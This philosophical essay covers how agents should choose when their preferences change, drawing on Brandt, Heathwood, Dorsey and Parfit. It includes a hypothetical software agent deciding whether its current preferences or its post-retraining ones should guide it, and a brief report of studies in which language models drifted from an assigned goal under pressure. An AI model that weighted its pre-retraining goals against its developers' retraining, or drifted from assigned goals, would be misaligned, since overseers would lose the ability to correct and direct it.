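# How an agent should choose when its preferences will change

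## What it means for an agent's preferences to change

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. An agent is anything that can weigh options and act on one of them, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Most of the theory treats the agent's wants as fixed, but wants change. People care about different things at sixty than at twenty, and engineers who retrain a software system may alter what it pursues. The standard advice is to take the option one most prefers, which is hard to follow when an agent prefers one option now and knows it will prefer another later.

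Philosophers and economists have written most of the literature on this problem with people in mind, but researchers have more recently begun to study it in artificial agents. The first question in both cases is what counts as a change of preference, because several different things look like one to an observer.

### Orderings and numbers

A preference is a comparison between two options, and an agent's preference ordering consists of all its comparisons. Decision theorists usually require an ordering to satisfy two axioms, completeness and transitivity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, the agent finds A at least as good as B, or B at least as good as A, or both (in which case it is indifferent). Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then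 C is at least as good as A.

The usual defence of transitivity is that violating it costs money. Someone who likes B at least as well as A, and C at least as well as B, but strictly prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to get A back. Completeness is easier to doubt, because a sensible person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

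If an ordering over a finite set of options meets both conditions, a utility function can represent it by assigning higher numbers to more preferred options. So far only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, −5 represent the same preferences. To measure how much more an agent prefers one thing to another, theorists use lotteries. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has utility 1 and Cardiff has utility 5, then Bangkok has utility 4. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

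Because of this freedom, we can't use utility numbers to distinguish two people who have the same ordering and the same attitudes to lotteries, even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it merely the least bad option. Adding or comparing their utilities therefore means nothing without some further assumption. The encyclopedia entry makes this point about two people, but it also holds for one agent at two times, so a utility of 10 today can't be compared with a utility of 10 next month without a common scale.

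Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, while a tradition in economics takes them to be only patterns of choice. The second view is easier to test on software, and researchers have tried it on large language models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) put forced choices between pairs of outcomes to 23 models and found that a utility function fitted the answers better as the models grew larger. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to seven models predicted choices left out of the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944. But that paper is about a gap between such utilities and what the models do. A consistent ordering in a model's answers is some evidence about its preferences, but it does not establish that the ordering drives the model's behaviour.

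### Plans that stay best

An agent that plans a sequence of choices is time-consistent if its earlier best plan is still its best plan when the later steps arrive. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) defines an agent's preferences as time-inconsistent if its best plan from one moment differs from its best plan worked out afresh at a later moment, at any point that both plans cover.

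Their example is a gambler who plans to keep playing while she wins and to leave once she starts losing. At the table, she instead leaves when she is ahead and plays on when she is behind. Her taste for money need not have changed. She distorts probabilities in the way that cumulative prospect theory (a psychological model of choice under risk) describes, so she evaluates the same run of bets differently at the start than she does halfway through.

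Time inconsistency and preference change are different, though they often occur together. An agent can be time-inconsistent even if its tastes never change. It can also change its preferences and remain time-consistent, for instance if two options it was never going to pick swap places at the bottom of its ranking.

Time inconsistency also doesn't make an agent irrational in the economists' sense. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) argues that it isn't irrational for a person to disagree with her past self, just as it isn't irrational for two people to disagree. An agent meets the economists' definition if its preferences at each moment are complete and transitive and it picks what it then most prefers. That seems right, but the standard is weak. An agent can meet it with every choice and still produce a sequence of choices that goes badly by every one of its rankings.

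### Four cases that look alike

Suppose an agent preferred X to Y last year and now prefers Y to X. The simplest explanation is that it has learned something. A walker who leaves her umbrella at home, then hears the forecast and goes back for it, ranks the outcomes as she did before but has revised how likely they are. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction formally for games with several rounds. A utility function scores outcomes, and a separate action-value function scores actions by the outcomes they can be expected to bring, given how the partner will respond. A new forecast of the partner's behaviour changes an action's value but not the utility function.

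News can also change what a person values. *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2021) mentions people whose values change after they are diagnosed with a serious illness, perhaps because of the shock or because they now see their society from outside its norm of health. Suppose a patient gives up her career after such a diagnosis. If she would take it up again on learning that the laboratory had mixed up the samples, the diagnosis only gave her information, but if she would still not want it, the diagnosis changed her ranking.

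A preference can also stay the same while the circumstances it depends on change. Pettigrew describes someone who prefers a rollercoaster to a vintage steam train at twenty but prefers the train at ninety. At both ages he wants whichever ride gives him more physical pleasure, but the rollercoaster that gave him a rush of adrenaline at twenty gives him nausea and a tight chest at ninety. If the outcomes are described fully enough to include the nausea, his preferences between them have not changed.

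Some economists and philosophers have hoped to treat every apparent change of preference this way. Pettigrew objects that it is often hard to find anything that fills the role of pleasure in the rollercoaster case. For example, it is hard to name something a person would want steadily, before and after adopting a child, that explains both not wanting to be a parent beforehand and wanting it afterwards. One could write the person's current tastes into the description of the outcome ("being a parent while wanting to be one"). Then no ranking would ever change, but only because of how the outcomes are described, and the person would still have to decide whether to adopt the child.

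Discounting, which gives a reward less weight the further off it is, can also reverse an agent's preferences. In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps ahead counts for 1/(1 + t) of its full size, so its weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the reversal with an agent who is thinking of joining a gym. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has a reward of 30. The agent can go home either before or after buying the membership, for a reward of 0.

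At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1. Going home at once is worth 0, and buying the membership and then going home is worth −1, so the agent buys the membership. After that, exercise is the immediate step and the benefits are one step away, so carrying on is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is still worth 0, so the agent goes home and never uses the membership.

People do something similar with money. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) cites the finding that many people prefer \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, but thirty days later prefer \$100 immediately to \$110 the next day. By a known theorem, the only kind of discounting that never causes such reversals is exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same proportion for every step of delay.

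In one sense the gym-goer's preference has changed, since the gym-goer ranks the same dated events differently at two moments. But a single formula yields both rankings. The values −16 and 30 stayed the same, as did the rule for discounting them, so anyone who knew the formula could have predicted the reversal from the dates. It is better to distinguish this case from one in which the 30 itself changes to 5.

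That last case is preference change in the strict sense. The agent comes to rank the same fully described outcomes differently, and the change can't be explained by new beliefs, altered circumstances, or a date drawing nearer. Pettigrew's main example is a person deciding whether to adopt a child. This person has close friends, spends much of his free time helping to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and prefers that life to a parent's. He also expects that if he adopts, he will come to prefer raising the child. He may know what both lives contain, and his current ranking of them will still differ from the one he expects to have as a parent.

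### Change that comes anyway and change that a choice brings about

The prospective parent's values will change only if he adopts, but other changes happen whatever a person chooses. Pettigrew cites the slow move across the political spectrum that some people make as they age, which may have no particular cause. His contrasting example is a recruit who values self-direction but joins the police knowing that officers nearly always adopt the force's more conformist values. Similarly, according to Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they join.

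Whether the choice itself causes the change matters when an agent tries to decide by consulting their later self. If the change is coming regardless, the agent will have the same later preferences whichever option they take. If the choice causes the change, the later preferences depend on which option they take. If the prospective parent adopts, he will be glad that he did. If he does not, he will keep his present values and be glad about that.

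*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews psychological work that bears on how common this second sort of change is. In these studies, people who had made a choice came to value the chosen option more and the rejected option less. The effect appeared most often where the initial preference was weak or uncertain. These findings are decent evidence that choosing can strengthen a very weak preference, but much weaker evidence for complete reversals like the parent's.

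Many causes of preference change can't be classed simply as things that happen to an agent or as results of its own choices. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies artificial agents using a model of step-by-step choice called the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It repeats a list of causes from the economics literature that includes maturation, habit formation and social influence. Maturation happens to everyone, habits develop from what a person does, and social influence can be either kind of cause, depending on whether the person chose the people around them.

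For artificial agents, the most obvious source of preference change is retraining, in which developers deliberately modify a trained system and may alter what it pursues. How much its preferences change depends on the training method and the data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, further trained eleven versions of one language model. The versions' initial answers to survey questions ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, brought every version back to even-handedness when the examples were about evenly mixed. Direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another in a pair, left the versions close to where they had started when the data were balanced. *Value Drifts* (2025) likewise found that preference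 optimisation on widely used datasets hardly changed a model's values, though data with a sharper contrast in values did change them. An agent that knows only that its developers will retrain it therefore knows little about what it will want afterwards.

Drift is a gradual change in what an agent pursues that nobody chose, and the evidence for it in language models is harder to interpret. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal in a simulated stock-trading job, such as keeping the portfolio's emissions low, and then sent them messages that pushed them towards a rival goal. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best one kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word-sized pieces of text) in the hardest setting. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models in the same simulation and found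 that such messages alone did not make them drift. Several did drift, however, when they continued from the record of a weaker model that had already drifted.

It is unclear whether any of this is preference change in the strict sense. Arike and colleagues measure behaviour and make no claim about internal states. Some of Menon and colleagues' models identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones. That looks more like poor execution than a new ranking of goals.

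### A constructed example

A hypothetical software agent has a stock of computing time and knows that its developers will retrain it next month. It can use the time now to build a small climate model, or save it, in which case the retrained agent will use it next month to build either a full climate model or a protein database. There is enough time for only one of the three. The agent knows how it values each outcome today and how it will value each after retraining.

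| Outcome | Utility now | Utility after retraining | When its value arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full climate model | 10 | 4 | Next month |
| Small climate model | 6 | 3 | This month |
| Protein database | 0 | 10 | Next month |

Suppose also that retraining teaches the agent no new facts, that the full model would be just as accurate and the database just as complete no matter who built them, and that the numbers already include how the agent values waiting. Then the two columns differ only because the agent's preferences change. The developers have fixed the date of retraining, so this change will happen whatever the agent does.

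The best plan by today's numbers is to save the time and build the full climate model. Next month the agent's numbers will be different, and the best use of the saved time will be to build the database. The agent is therefore not time-consistent, and it knows this before it acts. It cannot decide which project to build by comparing the 10 at the top of each column, because multiplying every number in the second column by a hundred would describe the same later preferences.

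Pettigrew's question about the prospective parent applies to this agent, which must decide today how to use its computing time. Should it choose using its current utilities, the utilities it will have once the full model or the database exists, or a combination of the two?

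## Brandt's argument that changing desires leave no overall ranking

The moral philosopher Richard Brandt asked a similar question about people. Suppose a father wants to do what is best for his son, and takes that to be whatever most satisfies the son's desires. If those desires will change, which of them should the father satisfy? Brandt thought every answer he examined was implausible, and took this as a reason to stop measuring welfare by desires.

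### What Brandt claims

Brandt's *Two Concepts of Utility* (1982) compares two accounts of welfare for utilitarians, who need such an account because they judge acts and institutions by how much welfare they produce. Welfare is enjoyable experience on the happiness theory, and getting what one wants on the desire theory, which many economists hold and which Brandt had defended in 1966.

"Getting" what one wants here means only that the wanted thing happens. Someone who wants a friend in India to receive a letter gets what she wants once the letter arrives, even if she never hears about it and feels no pleasure. *The Utilitarian Ethics of R. B. Brandt* (1993), a critical study of his later essays, stresses this point because other writers often use "desire satisfaction" to include the enjoyment that follows.

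Brandt then imagines that we know everything a person will want at every moment of his life, and everything that each act would bring about. Even so, he argues, there is "no plausible way" to decide which of two acts would satisfy the person's desires more. He thinks each possible rule for counting desires ranks the options in a way we have no good reason to accept. He does not argue that the rules contradict themselves or fail to rank the options, so his conclusion is only that no rule is acceptable, which is weaker than the claim that there is no ranking.

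Brandt came closer to the second in an earlier book, *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal* (Dorsey 2011) quotes a passage from it in which he calls the idea of maximising desire satisfaction over a lifetime "unintelligible". If the idea were unintelligible, it could not rank anything. But the reason he gives is that some desires seem not to count, which shows only that the idea is incomplete until someone explains which ones do.

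Later readers differ on how strong Brandt's conclusion is. The editors of the volume that contains the 1982 essay write that one version of the desire theory may be coherent, though Brandt doubts its plausibility. In this version, the aim at each decision is to satisfy the desires held at that moment. Heathwood (2006) writes in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that Brandt came to see an "irremediable defect" in every form of the theory. Brandt does announce that conclusion, but he could not establish it by going through a list of rules.

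### The rules he rejects

The argument has five steps:

1. The best act for a person is the one that most satisfies his desires over his life.
2. People want the same event at some times and not at others, or want it more at some times than at others.
3. When this happens, comparing two acts requires a rule about which times' desires count, and for how much.
4. Every available rule is implausible.
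5. So the desire theory has no acceptable account of which act is best.

In Brandt's main example, a father is choosing between a Greek lexicon and a ten-speed bicycle, which are about the same price, for his son's twentieth birthday. From age 6 to 18, the son's desire for a bicycle has strength 10 and his desire for a lexicon has strength 0. From 19 until some time after 20, his desire for the lexicon is 15 and for the bicycle 5. After that, his desire for the lexicon falls to 1, while his desire for the bicycle stays at 5.

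Brandt does not work out any totals, but two more assumptions are enough to calculate them. Suppose the son's passion for Greek lasts from his nineteenth birthday to his twenty-second, and he dies at eighty. Multiplying each strength by the number of years it lasts gives the first two rows below.

| Desires that count | Lexicon | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|
| All desires over the whole life | 103 | 435 |
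| Desires from the twentieth birthday onwards | 88 | 300 |
| Desires on the twentieth birthday only | 15 | 5 |
| Desires just before death only | 1 | 5 |

Every row ranks the two presents, so the father has no shortage of rankings. He lacks a reason to prefer one row to another.

Adding up the desires of a whole life seems artificial to Brandt. It makes the value of the lexicon depend on how long the son wanted it, including days when he didn't think about it, and on how long he would be glad of it afterwards, even if he never thought of it again. Brandt finds the rule somewhat plausible, since a gift seems better justified if the gladness lasts five years than if it lasts one day. But the rule also implies that we can benefit people who died long ago by doing what they once wanted, and Brandt has no inclination to maximise welfare in that sense. He says we have another reason to respect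 wills, because doing so lets living people control what happens to their estates.

The natural repair is to ignore past desires. What the son didn't want at eight doesn't help us decide what to give him at twenty. In another example, from Brandt's 1979 book, his six-year-old son decides that he would like to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Brandt thinks a parent planning for the boy's lifetime well-being hardly needs to consider this wish, and he adds that we ignore our own past desires too.

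Brandt then asks what entitles a desire theorist to leave out past desires. If satisfying a desire only requires that the desired thing happen, an act today can satisfy a desire from forty years ago. Past happiness is different, because nothing anyone does today can add to it. Brandt also describes a case, from the philosophers Derek Parfit and James Griffin, in which past desires seem to matter. For most of his life, a sceptic who rebelled against a religious upbringing wants nobody to call a priest when he is dying. On his deathbed he weakens, as he had feared he would, and asks for one. If past desires count for nothing, we should send for the priest, and Brandt expects some people to be uncomfortable with that. He doesn't treat the case as decisive. A desire theorist could reply that the deathbed request is not what the man would want if he were thinking clearly.

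Leaving out later desires as well simplifies the arithmetic, since the father could then count only what his son wants on the day he receives the present. Against this, Brandt describes a person who badly wants an expensive wedding, both when deciding on it and on the day, but afterwards strongly wishes the money had gone on durable goods. Some philosophers would insist that this later wish counts.

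Counting only the person's final wish would be no better. Suppose we give someone a thing that he likes very much and is glad of for many years, but near the end of his life he wishes intensely that he had lived a spartan life of intellectual achievement. Brandt doubts that giving it to him was a mistake.

Dates raise another problem, since a wedding takes a day but the son will own his present for years. Brandt suggests averaging the son's desire for a present over the whole time he owns it. If he keeps both presents until he dies, the averages are about 1.5 for the lexicon and 5 for the bicycle, so the third row of the table reverses.

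Brandt thinks most people would sympathise with a simpler policy, on which the father adopts whatever priorities the son has when the father buys the present. If the son ignores his own past and future desires, the father ignores them too. But the son may want to satisfy his desires over his whole life as fully as possible, and then he has no answer to give his father, because he faces the same problem. Someone might still defend the policy as an efficient way to satisfy a person's desires in the long run. That defence needs a definition of long-run satisfaction, and the only ones available are those Brandt has already found implausible.

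### Looking for desires that don't change

Desire theorists often count only the desires a person would have if he were better informed. This might exclude the dying sceptic's request. But Heathwood argues that even these desires may not stay fixed, because a fully informed person can still change what he wants for its own sake. He seems right, and Pettigrew's prospective parent is an example.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* reviews a different proposal, by George, which relies on second-order preferences (preferences about which preferences to have). An addict may want a drug every day but steadily want not to want it. George argues that most preference changes are first-order, and that welfare can still be compared as long as the second-order preferences don't change along with the first-order ones. This works well for the addict, but it doesn't help with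 the prospective parent if he comes to endorse his new preferences. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, adds that counting only the desires people want to have would exclude too much, since animals and unreflective people have no second-order desires and their lives can still go well.

### Why Brandt turns to happiness

Brandt proposes counting moments of enjoyment instead. He defines a person as enjoying an experience if it makes him want to continue or repeat it for its own sake, and the more strongly it makes him want this, the more he enjoys it. For example, a person enjoys a dish of ice cream if the taste is making him want to finish it.

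To compare the two presents, the father would estimate how much happier his son would be with the bicycle than with the lexicon at each future moment of the son's life. He could plot these differences on a graph, above the horizontal axis where the son is happier with the bicycle and below it where he is happier with the lexicon. If the area above the axis is larger than the area below, the bicycle is the better present. The father still needs to know what his son will want at various ages, because this affects what the son will enjoy, but he no longer needs to decide which age's wishes to follow.

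The wedding is an easy case for the happiness theory. Enjoyment of the day counts according to how strong it is at the time. Later regret counts only when the person actually feels it, so someone who never thinks back on the day loses nothing. Brandt gives other reasons for the theory, including the claim that all our intrinsic desires go back, directly or by association, to pleasant experiences. But when he compares it with the rules for counting desires, he appeals to the clarity of its calculation, and he remarks that perhaps "the despised happiness theory is not so bad after all".

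Brandt's happiness theory escapes the original difficulty because how enjoyable a moment was depends only on what the person wanted at that moment, so desires at other times can't change the answer. It is less clear whether this favours happiness over desire. Brandt anticipates the objection that his theory is itself a kind of desire theory, since it defines enjoyment by a want. He answers that it values an experience because the person wants it to continue, which is different from wanting the experience itself, but he admits that the difference is too fine to rely on. Heathwood goes further and argues that pleasure consists in wanting something and believing that one is getting it. On his account, the most plausible happiness theory and the most plausible desire theory are the same theory, so both avoid the difficulty.

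The happiness theory also requires measurements that can be compared across time. Brandt proposes to use memory, for instance of how frustrated a person felt when an experience stopped, or of how much he was willing to pay for more. But Brandt also observes that seasickness seems less bad when one is planning the next voyage. He uses this against a rival definition of happiness, but it is equally a reason to distrust memories of how intense an experience was.

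For choosing between conflicting preferences, a more important limit is that a person may not accept happiness as the standard for ranking his options. Brandt grants that someone might prefer a successful life to a happy one, and be right that the two differ. If he prefers success at twenty and religious duty at sixty, ranking his options by total happiness applies a standard he accepts at neither age. Total happiness may still be the right account of welfare, but a person who cares about other things would need another reason to be guided by it.

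### Counting desires only while one gets their objects

Heathwood thinks a desire theorist can solve the problem without Brandt's conversion. He imagines a man who has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life. A week before the party, the man comes to want easy listening instead, and he will go on wanting it. Counting all his desires seems to imply that we benefit him by playing rock and roll, but that would be like force-feeding him something he no longer wants.

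Counting only the desires the man has when he chooses also gives the wrong answer. Suppose he wants pushpin (a simple children's game) today, but from tomorrow he will want poetry for the rest of his life. Having pushpin permanently instead of poetry would not benefit him.

Heathwood's solution counts a desire only if the person has it when he gets its object. This favors easy listening at the man's party and poetry in the years to come. It also ranks a future event the same way whenever someone applies it, because the date of the event determines which desires count. Brandt's own list includes a similar policy, which counts the desires a person has when the event happens and spreads long-lasting goods over the period in which he has them.

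For that reason it has the same problem as the wedding case. Heathwood's later survey describes a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but is strongly averse to it when the day comes. It seems best to let him stay on the ground. But Heathwood concedes that if the man will regret this for years, forcing himself to jump may have been in his interests. A desire theorist might then count desires about the present and the past but leave out desires about the future. One possible reason for treating them differently is that a person can be aware that a desire about the past has come true but can't yet experience the satisfaction of a desire about the future.

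In his 2006 paper, Heathwood prefers a different theory, on which a person is better off whenever he wants something and believes that he has it or will have it. The man then benefits for decades from believing that there will be rock and roll at his party, and in the last week from believing that there will be easy listening. Each belief counts in proportion to the strength of his desire at the time, and the sum is the value of his life. The drawback is that nothing he never learns of can harm him directly. A spouse's secret affair would not make his life worse if it left all his experiences and beliefs as they were.

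These theories have more trouble when the agent's own choice changes its desires. Heathwood repeats an example in which Parfit offers to inject someone with an addictive drug. The person will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which Parfit will always supply. If we add up satisfied desires, this seems to improve the person's life, but few people would accept the offer. *Hidden Desires* describes a related objection, that the desire theory makes people indifferent between satisfying a desire they already have and replacing it with an equally strong new one and satisfying that. On such a view, the prospective parent's present attachment to his evening club gives him no special reason to keep it.

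Apart from the problem of regret, Heathwood's rule therefore seems a good answer to Brandt when a person's tastes will change whatever they choose, but it is a worse one when they are deciding whether to change their desires.

### Benefits that fall at the time of the desire

Dorsey holds that a satisfied desire benefits a person at the time he has the desire, no matter when its object comes about. If someone wants in 2008 to climb Mount Everest and does so in 2010, the climb makes him better off in 2008. Dorsey defends this strange-sounding view by appealing to what desire theorists already accept. Part of the appeal of their theory is that nothing counts as good for a person at a time when he doesn't care about it. They also accept that events a person never experiences can benefit him. If an event can benefit him from far away in space, Dorsey sees no principled reason why it can't do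 so from far away in time.

Dorsey has several replies to the roller-coaster case. A child who wants a roller-coaster ride at fifty usually wants it only if he still wants it then. Even if the boy's wish is unconditional, his father has good reason to expect that stronger contrary desires will outweigh it, so planning for it now would be unwise. Finally, if the father somehow knows that the wish is unconditional and that his son will be indifferent to the ride at fifty, Dorsey accepts that arranging it would benefit the boy. Brandt would presumably see this as a reason to give up the theory, and it is hard to see what further argument could change either philosopher's mind.

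Dorsey also answers the charge that a desire theorist cannot explain why we neglect our past desires. Suppose a person strongly wants to play the organ at some later date, but when the date arrives he would slightly prefer not to. If playing benefits his earlier self more than it harms his later self, and he ought to maximise the welfare of his whole life, then he ought to play, which seems absurd.

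But Dorsey points out that a happiness theorist would face the same absurdity if time travel were possible. A man could send a book of knock-knock jokes back to his twelve-year-old self, who would laugh at it more than the man would now. If we think he may reasonably keep the book, that is because we think prudence concerns only present and future benefits. A desire theorist can appeal to the same restriction. Dorsey leaves open whether the restriction is correct, but he argues that the organ case can't refute his account of welfare unless we first settle what prudence requires.

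This is a good defence of the desire theory of welfare, but it does not supply an overall ranking. Suppose the organ player's earlier desire to play has a strength of 10 and his later aversion a strength of 1. If only present and future benefits matter, playing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 when he looks ahead to it. When the date arrives, the benefit of 10 is in the past, and playing is worth −1. His best plan has changed, so he is not time-consistent. If past benefits matter as well, playing is worth 9 on both dates and he has a single ranking, but that ranking requires him to play for the sake of a desire he no longer has.

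### How much the argument proves

Even those who take desires seriously need not accept Brandt's first premise, that the best act is the one that most satisfies a person's desires over his life. Some philosophers rank whole lives by which of them the person would most like to lead, without adding up separate satisfactions. This avoids Parfit's drug problem, because the addict can prefer a life without the addiction. But people also change their minds about which whole life they would like, as does the man who regrets not having been spartan, so Brandt's problem remains.

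Brandt's premise that desires change is clearly true, but not all his examples are preference changes in the strict sense. People who lose their appetite for steak after eating one may have had the same preference all along, to eat steak when hungry but not when full. Better examples are the young man who loses interest in Greek and the older man who loses interest in pleasure and wants to contribute something to the world.

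Brandt ends by conceding that a desire theorist could restrict the theory to cases where the relevant desire is roughly stable, and might claim that these cases are the most frequent and important.

A rule for settling disagreements is also unnecessary when the agent's preferences at different times agree. At every age, the son prefers the bicycle to, say, a tie he would never want. The principle of dominance across times ranks the bicycle above the tie without adding up his desires from different ages. So even if Brandt is right about every rule on his list, changing desires still leave a partial ranking.

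Where the son's preferences at different times do differ, adding up the strengths of his desires requires those strengths to be comparable across times, which Brandt takes for granted. He measures them on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, which is built from choices between lotteries and so has an arbitrary zero and unit at each time. Multiplying all the numbers for the years of enthusiasm for Greek by twenty would leave the son's preferences in those years unchanged. But it would change the totals from the twentieth birthday onwards to 658 for the lexicon and 490 for the bicycle, and the lexicon would win. This objection to adding is more serious than Brandt's complaint about artificiality. It doesn't apply to the policy of consulting a single moment, which requires no comparison between scales.

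The weakest step in Brandt's argument is from "each of these rules is implausible" to "no rule is plausible". Argument by elimination works only if the list is complete, and Brandt gives no reason to think that his is. Heathwood's theory about belief is not on it, and Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* develops another desire-based theory. Brandt also states no conditions that every acceptable rule must meet, so he has no impossibility proof like Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which derives a contradiction from such conditions for rules that combine several people's rankings.

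Brandt's verdicts about cases do not contradict one another either. Heathwood mentions a kind of theory that excludes only past desires that were conditional on their own persistence. Suppose we add up the remaining past desires with all present and future ones. The six-year-old's wish for a roller-coaster ride drops out if it was conditional in this way, as an ordinary child's wish would be. The sceptic's wish counts, because he feared that he would weaken and wanted no priest even then. Later regrets about the wedding also count, and many years of gladness can outweigh a final wish for a spartan life.

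This rule fits all four of Brandt's cases. He could still call it artificial, since it counts desires that the person never thinks about, and it needs a common scale. These are reasons to be dissatisfied with it, but they don't show that a better rule is impossible.

### From welfare to goals

Brandt asks about benefiting someone, but an agent that merely has goals may not be trying to benefit anyone, including itself. The hypothetical software agent wants a climate model now and will want a protein database after retraining. The example doesn't imply that the agent has experiences or that its life can go well or badly. If it has no experiences, it has no happiness for the happiness theory to measure. Brandt's worry about unnoticed satisfactions is also unpersuasive here, because an agent that wants an accurate climate model may not care whether it ever learns that the model is accurate.

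An agent that wants one ranking with authority over its preferences both before and after retraining also needs a rule for which of them count and how to compare their strengths. Heathwood's rule, applied to goals instead of welfare, would score each project by the preferences the agent has when the project's value arrives. That gives 10 for the database, 6 for the small climate model and 4 for the full one. But the later column has no fixed unit, and halving its numbers would put the small climate model ahead of the database by 6 to 5.

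Brandt thought that people deciding for themselves hardly face the question of whether their past or future desires should determine what they do. In a note, he explains that what a person does depends on his desires and beliefs at the time of action. He makes an exception for people who have a second-order desire to be rational in some sense, or to satisfy their past or future desires. This is a plausible account of what moves people to act, but it doesn't settle which preferences ought to guide an agent. And an agent that asks the question already has the kind of second-order concern for which Brandt makes an exception.

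Formal work on agents with goals often avoids the difficulty by assumption. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) adopts an axiom that requires an agent to have the same preferences today about tomorrow's actions as it will have tomorrow. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) offers a similar condition, sequential consistency, that we may want to impose on goals. Let h be a possible history, A and B two possible continuations of it, and C a plan that might lead to h. Sequential consistency requires that the agent prefer A to B after h if and only if, in advance, it prefers the version of C that continues with A after h to the version that continues with B.

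The software agent violates this condition. Let h be the history in which it saves its computing time and its developers retrain it, let A be building the database, and let B be building the full climate model. After h the agent prefers A, but today it prefers the plan that continues with B. An agent that satisfied the condition would never face this conflict, but the condition does not determine whether an agent that violates it should act on today's preference or next month's.

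## Letting the preferences of one time decide

The simplest answer is that an agent should act on the preferences it has when it chooses. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls this the present-aim theory and defends it against the self-interest theory, according to which each person should do whatever would be best for himself over his whole life.

### Acting on present preferences

Parfit describes three versions of his theory. On the instrumental version, a person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil his present desires. The deliberative version replaces these with the desires he would have now if he knew the relevant facts and was thinking clearly. The critical version adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required. *Parfit's P* identifies this as the version Parfit recommends. One of his examples of an irrational desire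 is wanting to suffer great pain at some future time, while knowing that one will hate it and gain nothing by it.

All of these versions allow for concern about the distant future. A person can want now that Venice should survive long after his death, and the critical version may even require him to care equally about every part of his own future. But on the instrumental version, a desire that he will have later but doesn't have now gives him no reason to act now.

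Parfit's main argument compares times with people. The self-interest theory lets you ignore other people's desires because they are not yours, so Parfit asks why you can't also ignore desires that are not yours now. A defender of the theory might reply that it matters whose desire it is but not when they have it. In that case, past desires should count too. Parfit imagines that for fifty years he pays into a fund to save Venice, and his strongest desires are that the city be saved and that he be one of its saviours. Then he loses interest. If timing is irrelevant, he may have to keep paying for the rest of his life for the sake of desires he will never have again.

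Most people would reject that conclusion. But a self-interest theorist who leaves out past desires has conceded that timing matters, so he needs another reason to treat future desires like present ones. One possible reason is that a person will be there to feel frustrated if his future desires aren't met. That is a good reason when he would notice that they weren't met, but it doesn't cover desires about things he will never hear of.

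The case for present preferences is strongest when they rest on values. Parfit borrows an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a young man values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. Under the self-interest theory, he should give both sets of values equal weight, so he should hesitate to sign a petition that might embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks it irrational to give what one believes worthless the same weight as what one believes worth having. The young man can judge only by the values he now accepts, just as he can believe only what he now believes.

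One objection is that the agent's later values may be wiser. Parfit replies that an agent who expects a particular change of mind, and thinks the later view better justified, has in effect already changed his mind. This seems right when the agent knows what he will come to think. If he expects to grow wiser but can't predict how, he has a present reason to keep his options open, which is also compatible with Parfit's theory.

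*The Desire Machine*, a paper on the desire theory of welfare, objects that judging changes by prior desires is too conservative. People tend to bring about what they desire, so losing a desire makes its object less likely. Judged by a child's desires, growing up would therefore be a mistake. This overstates the problem, because many desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, a child who wants to ride a roller coaster at fifty usually wants this only if they will still want it then. But the objection does apply to unconditional goals, presumably including the software agent's goal of a climate model.

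Parfit's own hard case concerns a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse her consent if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man who asks as a corrupted later self. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke the document.

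Normally, a person who has received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit compares this to a general who orders an attack at dawn and tells his troops to disregard any later contrary order. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Exceptions apply when someone's judgement is clouded, as with an addict begging for cigarettes, but the middle-aged nobleman's judgement is clear. Parfit thinks that the nobleman's wife could still believe herself bound, if she thinks that she made her promise to the young man and that he has, in a sense, ceased to exist.

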